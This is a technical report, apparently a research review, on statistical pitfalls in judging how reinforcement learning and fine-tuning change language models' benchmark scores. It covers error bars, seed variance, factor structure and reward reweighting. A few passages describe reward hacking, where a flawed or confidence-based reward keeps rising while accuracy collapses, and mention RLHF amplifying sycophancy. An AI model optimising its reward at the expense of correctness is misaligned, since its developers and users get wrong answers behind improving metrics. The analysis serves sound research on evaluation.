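Diamond clearly separates some of these methods but not others. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on several datasets. Its score rose from 44.1% to 63.3% after training on long, verified solutions to mathematics problems, but fell to 38.4% after training on a collection with lower-quality solutions. These were its best and worst results, and they are 25 points apart, or about 49 questions. The rewards that Ai and colleagues compared differ by at most 2.5 points on any one model, or about five questions, too few to establish which reward is better.

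GPQA can hardly detect a loss of knowledge in a very weak model, because the model already scores near the 25% expected from guessing. In the study by Hou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.7% before training and 30.3% after reinforcement learning. The rise may reflect real progress, but if training had destroyed all of the model's scientific knowledge, it could still have scored about as well as before by guessing.

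## Why one benchmark score is weak evidence of generalisation

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its writers could have asked. If GPQA Diamond had a different 198 questions, a model would probably score a little higher or lower without being any better or worse at science. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. Scores also vary from one training run to the next. Even a gain too large to be due to chance on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

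### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set. The standard error estimates how far a measured score typically lies from the model's true score on that whole set. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a model that scores 40% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 198), or about 3.5 points. The true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score about 95% of the time. The table gives this 95% margin for typical scores on the four benchmarks.

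| Benchmark | Score | Questions | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70% | 14,042 | 0.39 | ±0.8 |
| AGIEval | 60% | 8,062 | 0.55 | ±1.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 60% | 6,511 | 0.61 | ±1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 40% | 198 | 3.48 | ±6.8 |

A model that scores 40% on GPQA Diamond could easily have a true score anywhere from 33% to 47%. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

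The standard error formula assumes that the questions are independent. In a reading test, several questions may concern the same passage, and a model that misreads it may get them all wrong. Miller corrects for this by treating such questions as a group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error by only about 10%. AGIEval's reading tasks have the same problem, and BBH may have it too, because many of its puzzles follow a common template.

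### Comparing two models on the same questions

The margin for a difference between two models is wider than the margin for either score, because both scores contain errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. Two models near 40% on GPQA Diamond would have to differ by almost 10 points to exceed the 95% margin.

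Treating two models' scores as independent usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them, since both models answer the same questions and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference on each question. For example, if training raises a model's score on GPQA Diamond by 10 questions, or 5.1 percentage points, the margin of error on that gain depends on how many answers changed.

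| Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after | Gain (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 5.1 | 1.4 to 8.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.1 | −0.3 to 10.4 |
| 45 | 35 | 5.1 | −3.8 to 13.9 |

Only the first result is clearly better than no change. A reader who sees just the two total scores can't tell the three cases apart.

Miller gives an example with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon wins by 2.5 points on MATH but loses by 3.1 on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The paired margins are about 1.3 points on MATH, 4.1 on HumanEval and 3.4 on MGSM, so only Galleon's win exceeds its margin, even though Dreadnought wins on two of the three benchmarks. When one method wins on one benchmark and loses on another (a ranking reversal), the first thing to check is whether both differences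 exceed their margins.

### Several answers to each question

A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, because it usually chooses each token partly at random. If it answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a single attempt still earns either full marks or none. Averaging several attempts reduces this part of the error.

Miller works through a case where the questions range evenly from ones the model never answers correctly to ones it always does. A second attempt at each question reduces the score's variance (the square of its standard error) by a third, and four attempts halve it. More attempts can never remove more than two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

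For a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, Miller calculates that making ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Detectable means that the tester would find the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equally good. Miller uses a variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which corrects the figures to 12.9 and 6.8 points. Even with ten attempts, a comparison on GPQA Diamond would usually fail to detect a difference of 2.5 points, the largest that Ai and colleagues found between their rewards on any one model.

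Testers can also make a model always give its most probable answer, but this doesn't remove the problem. A model with a 51% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly then gets full marks for it, while one with a 49% chance gets none. In Miller's example, the variance is as large as with one random attempt, and further attempts no longer reduce it.

### Variation between training runs

The margins so far apply to one trained model. A claim about a training method is broader, because the same method produces a slightly different model each time. Training uses random numbers, for instance to order the problems and sample the model's answers. A starting number called the seed determines these random numbers, so researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how much the results vary.

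Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, did this for ten versions of reinforcement learning. They were studying a problem that arises when one program generates the model's answers and another updates the model. Small numerical differences cause the two programs to assign different probabilities to the same token. A method called "exact ratio" corrects for this by weighting each token's update by the updating program's probability divided by the generating program's. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 give a weight of 1.2.

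The team trained Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat on 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with three seeds per method. They then tested the model on subjects it had not been trained on, including MMLU-STEM (the 19 science, technology and mathematics subjects in MMLU) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). The table gives the average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation over the three seeds.

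| Method | MMLU-STEM | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.95 | 72.61 |
| No correction | 49.96 ± 0.36 | 72.90 ± 0.65 |
| Exact ratio | 50.49 ± 2.21 | 67.49 ± 5.67 |

Exact ratio scores 0.5 points higher than no correction on MMLU-STEM and 5.4 points lower on ARC-Challenge, but these results don't establish which method is better on either test. Exact ratio's scores vary between seeds by more than either gap. Each method also has only three runs, and the 95% margin for the difference on ARC-Challenge is about 14 points.

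A researcher who had run each method only once could easily have missed this. With ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions, sampling error alone gives a margin of less than 4 points for the difference between two models, so a gap of 5.4 points would have looked convincing.

A plausible reason for the wide spread is that a token's weight can become very large when the two programs disagree sharply about it, so a few tokens can dominate an update. The peak gradient norm, which measures the size of the strongest update signal during a run, averaged 69.5 with the exact ratio and 2.5 without correction.

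### Trying many methods and reporting the best

Random error also tends to inflate the score of the top-ranked method. If several methods are equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will usually be too high, and the expected overestimate grows with the number of methods.

| Number of equally good methods | Expected error in the best score (points) |
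|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.1 |
| 5 | +2.3 |
| 10 | +3.1 |
| 20 | +3.7 |

A paper that reports only the best of ten methods could show a 3-point gain even if none of them works better than the others. If the researchers retested the winner on new questions and with new seeds, its advantage would probably disappear.

Testing on many benchmarks creates a similar problem. Testing five methods on four benchmarks gives 20 comparisons with the original model. If no method has any effect and the comparisons are independent, there is still a 64% chance that at least one comparison passes a 5% significance test.

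The settings of a single method matter too. Yu and colleagues propose a correction called calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which limits the weights and has an adjustable threshold. On the Qwen1.5 model, CIS averaged 34.78% over five mathematics tests. The next best method, IcePop, which ignores any token whose weight falls outside a fixed range, averaged 34.18%. Of the eight CIS thresholds reported, only the default beat IcePop. The second-best threshold averaged 34.08%.

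If a researcher picks a threshold because of its score on these tests, that score will overstate how well the method would do on others. To limit this, Yu and colleagues fixed three candidate thresholds before the runs and used the final version of each model rather than the best one from training. CIS also had the highest average on two other models, which is stronger evidence for it than its small lead on the first. They don't claim that CIS beats IcePop on the tests outside mathematics, because the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds.

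### One ability or several

A reliable gain on one benchmark would be strong evidence of generalisation if all benchmarks measured the same ability. To investigate whether they do, researchers use factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for intelligence tests. They take the scores of many models on many benchmarks and look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why the scores rise and fall together.

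In the simplest version, there is only one factor. The score of model *i* on test *k*, after rescaling so that all tests have the same mean and spread, is

*x*ᵢₖ = *λ*ₖ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢₖ.

Here *g*ᵢ is the model's general ability, *λ*ₖ is the test's loading (how closely its scores follow that ability), and *e*ᵢₖ is everything else that affects the score. A loading of 0.9 means general ability accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in that test's scores.

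Several studies have found a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, with an average loading of 0.81. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used results from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

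Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger pattern with a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation. For 19 models and five tests, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the best sum captured 90% of the variation. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so Krakauer also subtracted the average improvement over time. The figure fell to 77%, which is still high. In the same study, scores on BBH and MMLU had a correlation of 0.96, although this could be based on as few as five models.

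Other results suggest that benchmark scores reflect more than one ability. A single factor did not fit Ilić and Gignac's data well, and they added a weaker factor shared by some of the tests. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The third appeared mainly in tests of how well a model predicts the next token in ordinary text.

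Krakauer also looked for smaller groups of tests by removing the general component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer treats this as evidence of specialisation, but removing the component would produce an average near −1/4 anyway. The five tests contributed nearly equally to the component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a high score on one test has to be offset by lower scores on the others.

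The differences between the pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still had a correlation of 0.59, as one might expect if both depend on long reasoning, while GPQA Diamond and GSM8K had a correlation of −0.80. Krakauer also found signs of a second factor among models released since September 2024, but there were only four such models.

The largest of these studies, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), compares six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It fits each structure to part of the data and tests how well that structure predicts the rest. The measure is the chance that the structure gives a correct answer a higher predicted score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing.

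A structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark reached 0.95, while a single general factor reached 0.90, so the benchmarks do seem to measure something separate. Treating the benchmarks as completely unrelated also gave 0.95 but fitted the correlations between them worst. Hardy and colleagues therefore favour a general factor together with benchmark-specific ones. Many of the 4,000 models are fine-tuned or merged versions of the same few originals, so the sample contains much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

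### Differences between models and changes within one

The studies above mostly compare different models rather than following one model before and after training. Even with a strong general factor, they don't support the assumption that when training changes a model's score on one benchmark, its scores on the others change in the same way.

The invented example below shows why this matters. Four models of different sizes receive the same mathematics training.

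| Model | MMLU before | BBH before | MMLU after | BBH after | Change on MMLU | Change on BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 30 | 32 | 28 | 36 | −2 | +4 |
| Small | 45 | 44 | 44 | 47 | −1 | +3 |
| Medium | 60 | 62 | 61 | 63 | +1 | +1 |
| Large | 75 | 74 | 77 | 74 | +2 | 0 |

Across the four models, MMLU and BBH scores have a correlation above 0.99 both before and after training. But the changes in the two scores have a correlation of −1, since the models that gained most on BBH lost most on MMLU. The high correlation between scores comes almost entirely from differences between the models, which are as large as 45 points, while training moved the scores by a few points.

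Changes of this size are possible even when two benchmarks are very highly correlated. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU, so predictions of one score from the other have a typical error of √(1 − 0.96²), or 0.28, standard deviations. If BBH scores across models have a standard deviation of 20 points, the error is 5.6 points. Such predictions are good enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but their error is larger than many of the gains researchers report from post-training.

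The general factor probably reflects model size to a large extent. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for size. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, so the methods of psychology don't account for one. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on size and performance trends.

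Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variation in leaderboard scores to model size. When a researcher trains one model with two different rewards, its size stays constant, which removes this reason for benchmarks to agree. They also report that post-training can raise scores on some benchmarks while lowering them on others.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues allows a rough check because all their methods started from the same model. Across nine of the ten methods, average scores on MMLU-STEM and ARC-Challenge have a correlation of about 0.3. Random variation between seeds would lower the correlation even if the true effects agreed, and nine methods are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the correlation is much weaker than those between different models, which averaged 0.82 in Krakauer's study.

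### What an average hides

Researchers often average several benchmarks instead of relying on one, but opposite changes can then cancel out. Suppose training raises a model's MMLU score from 65% to 68% and lowers its GPQA Diamond score from 40% to 37%. The unweighted mean stays at 52.5%, even though the model answers about 420 more MMLU questions correctly, far more than chance would explain. On GPQA Diamond it answers six fewer questions correctly, which could easily be noise.

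In an unweighted mean of the four benchmarks, the smallest test, GPQA Diamond, also accounts for about 94% of the sampling variance, based on the standard errors in the first table. The mean has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, more than twice that of MMLU alone.

Shbita and colleagues report that their larger model averaged 63.31 across five benchmarks with their method and 64.95 with ordinary training. The loss of 1.64 points could mean that every score fell slightly, or that one fell by 8.2 points and the other four stayed the same. The average doesn't show which, and the difference matters to a user who needs the model for graduate science.

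Counting every question equally reduces the noise from small tests, but lets large tests outweigh the rest. Yu and colleagues combined 5,489 questions from five benchmarks outside mathematics, and 57% of them came from MMLU-STEM. After training with the exact ratio method, the model scored 0.75 points higher on the combined set but 5.1 points lower on ARC-Challenge. Because every method raised the combined score, the team concluded that training on GSM8K does not erase knowledge or coding ability. That conclusion is too strong for exact ratio, because the drop on ARC-Challenge may be noise, but the combined score cannot rule out a real loss.

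### Whether benchmarks measure what their names claim

A model can also make a real, repeatable gain on a benchmark without gaining much of the ability that researchers associate with the benchmark. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. This matters in practice, Kearns argues, because people who use a model to file taxes or teach mathematics need it to be good at mathematics, and its score on a particular set of problems matters to them only as evidence of that.

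Kearns cites earlier studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, sharply altered models' scores. Changing a name does not change the arithmetic, so those scores must partly depend on something else, such as how familiar the wording is. Mathematics training could raise a score by making a model less sensitive to wording, which would be useful but would not be better mathematical reasoning.

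Kearns suggests that combining many imperfect benchmarks should give a better estimate of an ability than any one of them. This works if the benchmarks have different faults, but it doesn't remove a fault they share. For example, MMLU, GPQA and most of AGIEval use multiple-choice questions, so a model that became better at eliminating unlikely options could improve on all three.

If a benchmark measured only its intended ability, then among models with the same level of that ability, a correct answer to one question would not make a correct answer to another more likely. Hardy and colleagues found pairs of questions whose answers were still related under all six structures. Two questions may be nearly the same, for example, so the benchmark counts one piece of knowledge twice. Hardy and colleagues also link about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings to the contributors who submitted the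 models. Some of that may reflect real differences in training, but it also includes differences in how contributors documented and submitted their models.

The general factor has no obvious meaning either. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical tendency for scores to rise together from a single underlying capacity that causes it. Models could do well on the same tests because they share a design, because they trained on much of the same text, or because newer models are better at everything. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence" because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

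Factor studies can still help researchers choose which benchmarks to use together. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor on the Hugging Face leaderboard and an additional overlap between GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Models that scored higher on one than their general ability predicted tended to do the same on the other. The paper attributes this to both tests relying on recalling and applying knowledge. If that is right, a gain on MMLU-Pro adds less evidence to a gain on GPQA than their different ranges of subjects would suggest, and a test such as BBH would be a more independent check.

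## How a reward can raise one score and lower another

Training with a reward makes some kinds of answer more common and others rarer. The same change can raise the score on one benchmark and lower it on another, because a quick answer from memory may work well on a history question and badly on a logic puzzle. Under simplified conditions, a short formula describes the effect on the training questions, but no such formula exists for questions very different from those. Researchers have to test which changes in the model's answers also appear there.

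### The reweighting formula

Reinforcement learning can push a model a long way from its starting point. To limit this, many researchers subtract a penalty from the reward, and training then tries to maximise

average reward − *β* × KL.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed. A larger *β* keeps the new model closer to the original.

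If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the best result for a given question would be

*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*.

Here *p*₀(*y*) is the old probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *Z* is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose *β* is 1 and two answers, each with a probability of 50%, have rewards of 1 and 0. The first answer gets a weight of 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 and the second keeps its 0.5, so the new probabilities are 73% and 27%. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered this result, which physicists call the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

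To find the effect on accuracy, let *c* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let E be the average over the starting model's answers. The new accuracy is

E[*c* exp(*r*/*β*)] / E[exp(*r*/*β*)].

If *r*/*β* is small, exp(*r*/*β*) is close to 1 + *r*/*β*, and the new accuracy is approximately

(E[*c*] + E[*rc*]/*β*) / (1 + E[*r*]/*β*) ≈ E[*c*] + (E[*rc*] − E[*r*]E[*c*])/*β*.

The last bracket is the covariance of reward and correctness, which is positive if correct answers tend to get higher rewards. So

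change in accuracy ≈ Cov(*r*, *c*) / *β*.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this for any measurable behaviour, writing *β* where this report writes 1/*β*. The paper uses the result to study how often models agree with a user's false beliefs, but it also applies to correctness. If the reward is correctness, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the old accuracy. With *p* = 25% and *β* = 10, accuracy rises by about 1.9 percentage points.

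In practice the penalty is often much weaker. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) sets *β* to 0.001, and some researchers leave the penalty out. The approximation then cannot predict the size of a change, and even the direction can reverse as training gets stronger. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. A reward model gives each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, except for one in a hundred wrong answers, which it mistakenly gives 5.

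| Strength of the penalty (*β*) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0 |
| 2 | 59.7 |
| 1 | 52.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 |

Correct answers still have a much higher average reward than wrong ones (1 versus 0.05), so gentle training helps, but strong training concentrates on the rare wrong answers with a reward of 5. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-K selection carries a similar risk without any training, because a larger K gives more weight to whatever is common among the highest-scoring answers.

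### Two habits and three benchmarks

The formula holds only for the training questions. Mathematics training doesn't reward MMLU answers, and it can change them only because the model uses the same parameters for every question. A habit that increases reward in mathematics can therefore spread to other subjects.

In an invented example, a model has two habits, short recall and long derivation, and uses each half the time. One reward makes recall 80% of its answers, and another makes derivation 80%. An extra reward of 1.39*β* for one habit is enough to change the ratio from 1:1 to 4:1, since exp(1.39) is about 4. With *β* = 0.1, that is only 0.14. The table gives scores in percent and assumes that the model uses the same new mix on all three benchmarks.

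| Benchmark | Accuracy of recall | Accuracy of derivation | Before training | 80% recall | 80% derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72 | 68 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 68.8 |
| BBH | 50 | 75 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| GPQA | 35 | 42 | 38.5 | 36.4 | 40.6 |

If the model uses recall on 80% of MMLU questions, for instance, its score is 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 68 = 71.2. Compared with the other reward, the reward that favours recall produces a score 2.4 points higher on MMLU, but 15 points lower on BBH and 4.2 points lower on GPQA. The rewards changed only how often the model used each habit, without teaching it any facts or making either habit more accurate.

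The reversal follows from the covariance. If we assume each habit earns the same reward on the benchmarks as in training, the approximation gives a score change of about 0.35 times the accuracy gap between the habits (the exact figure is 0.30). Recall is more accurate on MMLU, but derivation is more accurate on the other two benchmarks, so the MMLU score moves in the opposite direction from the other two.

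A researcher might miss part of the pattern because the GPQA difference is only about eight of Diamond's 198 questions, well within the noise, while the MMLU difference is about 340 questions. In principle, a model could also avoid the reversal by learning to use recall on MMLU and derivation elsewhere. It would then score 72, 75 and 42, better than either reward achieves.

### Answer length

The example assumes that every derivation fits within the tester's limit on answer length. If a quarter of the GPQA derivations ran past the limit and scored nothing, the accuracy of derivation would drop from 42% to 31.5%, below that of recall. The reward that favours derivation would then lower the GPQA score too. Such limits can greatly reduce scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 41% on Diamond because it could write only 2,048 tokens.

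Longer answers don't always score higher, even when they fit within the length limit. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) compares reinforcement learning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. On a Qwen mathematics model, the average response length was 653 with reinforcement learning alone and 10,832 with both. The model with longer answers did clearly better on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 29.6% to 22.1%, but only slightly better on MMLU-Pro, 49.6% to 48.3%. Their training also differed, so length may not be the cause of either difference.

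Some rewards shorten answers by accident. One example is a reward for answers to which the model's starting version assigns a high probability. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with each added token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with this kind of reward, using the logarithm of the probability. By the end of training, the model scored 19.6% on MATH-500. When they fixed the answer length to remove the advantage of short answers, it scored 60.0%. With a reward for correct answers, the scores were 66.9% with variable length and 65.8% with fixed length.

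### Answer format

Training can also make a model depend on one question format. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) made versions of MMLU-Pro with two, four, six, eight and ten options by removing wrong answers. They trained two models on each version with GRPO and tested them on all five versions. The table shows accuracy on the ten-option test.

| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
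|---|---|---|
| Two options | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| Two options, expanded to ten by the model itself | 56.12 | 50.71 |
| Four options | 56.19 | 48.57 |
| Ten options | 58.61 | 50.07 |

Guessing could explain only part of these results, since half of all guesses on two-option questions earn a reward. After adjusting for the difficulty of each test, Guo and colleagues found that models did best when training and test questions had the same number of options. Models trained on questions with more options than the test also did worse, even though the extra options made guessing harder during training. The researchers suggest that the models had adapted too closely to a particular number of choices.

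The benchmarks use different formats, so a model trained on four-option questions may gain more on MMLU than on BBH for reasons unrelated to knowledge or reasoning. Mathematics training that rewards a final number teaches another format. Wang and colleagues give examples in which a mathematics-trained model derived the right answer but chose the wrong option letter.

### Lucky guesses under GRPO

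An outcome reward treats a lucky guess exactly like a well-reasoned answer. GRPO can also give the guess a large weight. When *n*₊ answers in a group are correct and *n*₋ are wrong, the advantage of each correct answer works out as

*A*₊ = √(*n*₋/*n*₊).

When eight of sixteen answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. When only one is correct, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87. This larger advantage is useful if the model has found a rare solution to a hard problem, but on a multiple-choice question a single correct answer may well be a guess.

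Suppose a model reasons its way to the correct answer on 10% of its attempts at a four-option question and guesses on the rest. Correct guesses then make up 90% / 4 = 22.5% of all attempts, so more than two thirds of its rewarded answers are guesses.

Even so, GRPO should favour sound reasoning on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves this, assuming that correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. In the example, the average reward is 0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.47. In a large group, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of about +1.44, while guesses get about −0.16 because three quarters of them are wrong.

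The theorem is about averages, and a model may still learn from individual lucky guesses during training. Guo and colleagues tested this by varying how tempting the wrong option was in two-option questions. Qwen2-7B scored 46.98% after training with the most tempting wrong options and 39.87% with the least tempting. An obviously wrong option lets a model find the right answer without proper reasoning, so the reward carries less information.

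*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) also found that, in models that handle images as well as text, RLVR raised the share of correct answers on five benchmarks but not the share of answers that were both correct and backed by consistent reasoning. The latter share was 47.4% after RLVR and 54.7% with a reward that also ranked the correct answers to each question against one another.

Guessing is less likely to succeed on open-ended mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues classify 56% of the problems in a MATH training set as having a "bounded" answer, such as a whole number between −100 and 100, but a random guess in that range is right only 0.5% of the time. They also report that choosing at random among the ten most common answers would score 20.6%. That figure must be the share of problems that have one of those answers, and a random choice would score about 2%.

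To reduce the effect of lucky guesses, they gave every correct answer the same weight, no matter how rare, and adjusted the weight of wrong answers to balance it. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH.

| Test | Answer type | GRPO | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics | Multiple choice | 65.62 | 71.88 |
| AQuA | Multiple choice | 29.53 | 35.43 |
| MATH-500 | Open | 56.60 | 53.60 |

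The pattern fits the paper's explanation, because the new method raises scores where guessing is easy and lowers them where guessing is hard. But the evidence is weak. The SAT scores are consistent with a 64-question test, so the gain there would be four questions. DAPO, a version of GRPO with other changes, matched the new method on SAT mathematics and slightly beat it on AQuA, so something other than guessing may account for the gains.

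### Loss of stored knowledge

Training changes parameters that also store facts, so a model can get better at a task while forgetting something unrelated. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) measured this forgetting after training models for two agent tasks. One model's score on MMLU-Redux fell from 77.26% to 67.16% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 74.88% after reinforcement learning. A stronger model, starting at 87.75%, lost less than a percentage point with either method. The ten-point fall is too large to be sampling error, though some of it could come from a change in answer format.

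The KL penalty offers limited protection because it is computed only on the training questions. A model's answers in mathematics can stay close to those it gave before training while its answers about virology change. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point after finding that open reasoning models had lost some of their general abilities. As a remedy, the paper proposes mixing general tasks back into the training and adjusting the weight of each objective during training.

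Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause such losses. In *VerIF* (2025), training models to follow instructions raised their BBH scores and did not lower their general performance on tests that included MMLU-Pro. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns the model already has, whereas SFT makes it memorise new ones.

### Growing confidence

A model is well calibrated if answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Its overconfidence error, which counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

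A correctness reward without any penalty allows all the probability to end up on a single correct answer but doesn't require it, because any mixture of correct answers earns the same reward. Their claim that this collapse must happen is therefore too strong.

A model's confidence can affect its benchmark score by changing how many questions it answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models refuse less and attempt far more questions after RLVR. On a four-option test with no deduction for wrong answers, a model that starts guessing on the 10% of questions it used to skip gains about 2.5 points without knowing anything new. The same change would add almost nothing to its score on BBH tasks with written answers.

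*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT did but left the models overconfident, even on out-of-distribution questions. It also found that the starting models nearly always gave their final choice a high probability. Reinforcement learning therefore had few cautious answers to strengthen, as expected from the reweighting formula.

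Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence *q* and added a Brier score to the reward. This in effect subtracts (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1, so the model gets a higher reward on average for stating its confidence honestly. They report better calibration and no loss of accuracy. But when Ma and colleagues tried this method on Qwen3-8B, the model was less accurate than when trained with GRPO. They avoided the loss by applying separate rewards to the reasoning and to the stated confidence.

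### Rewarding confidence itself

Some methods use confidence as the reward, which removes the need for an answer key. The model might answer a problem many times and earn a reward whenever it agrees with its own most common answer. If that answer has probability *p*, the reweighting formula raises it to

*p* exp(1/*β*) / (*p* exp(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*).

Repeating this drives the probability towards 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. The process is called sharpening.

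*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with about 17,000 mathematics problems. In the early stages, training with the majority-vote reward worked as well as training with the correct answers. Later, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The paper concludes that these rewards help only while the model's confidence tracks correctness.

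Training the model separately on each of 25 problems made it more likely, in 22 cases, to give the answer it already gave most often, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three cases, its most common answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

In another experiment, the model trained on problems for which the most highly rewarded answer was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right. This shows that sharpening can carry over between problems, but not how often it helps, because the same two problems had improved in the earlier experiment.

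If sharpening spreads to distant tasks, it could easily reverse a ranking. In this invented example, a model ends up always giving what used to be its most common answer.

| | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the right answer is the most common | 80% | 30% |
| Probability of the right answer on those questions | 70% | 70% |
| Probability of the right answer on the others | 20% | 30% |
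| Accuracy before sharpening | 60% | 42% |
| Accuracy after sharpening | 80% | 30% |

These figures apply when the tester samples the model's answers at random. A tester who always took the most probable answer would get the same scores, 80% and 30%, before and after, so the scoring method could determine whether the effect appears at all.

### What the starting model can already do

The reweighting formula multiplies old probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, conclude that GRPO can strengthen what a model already does but cannot discover entirely new solutions. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *Q*, its new accuracy is

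*Qa* / (1 − *Q* + *Qa*), where *a* = exp(1/*β*).

The table uses *a* = 4, the same factor as in the example with two habits.

| Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 30.8 | 20.8 |
| 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 90 | 97.3 | 7.3 |

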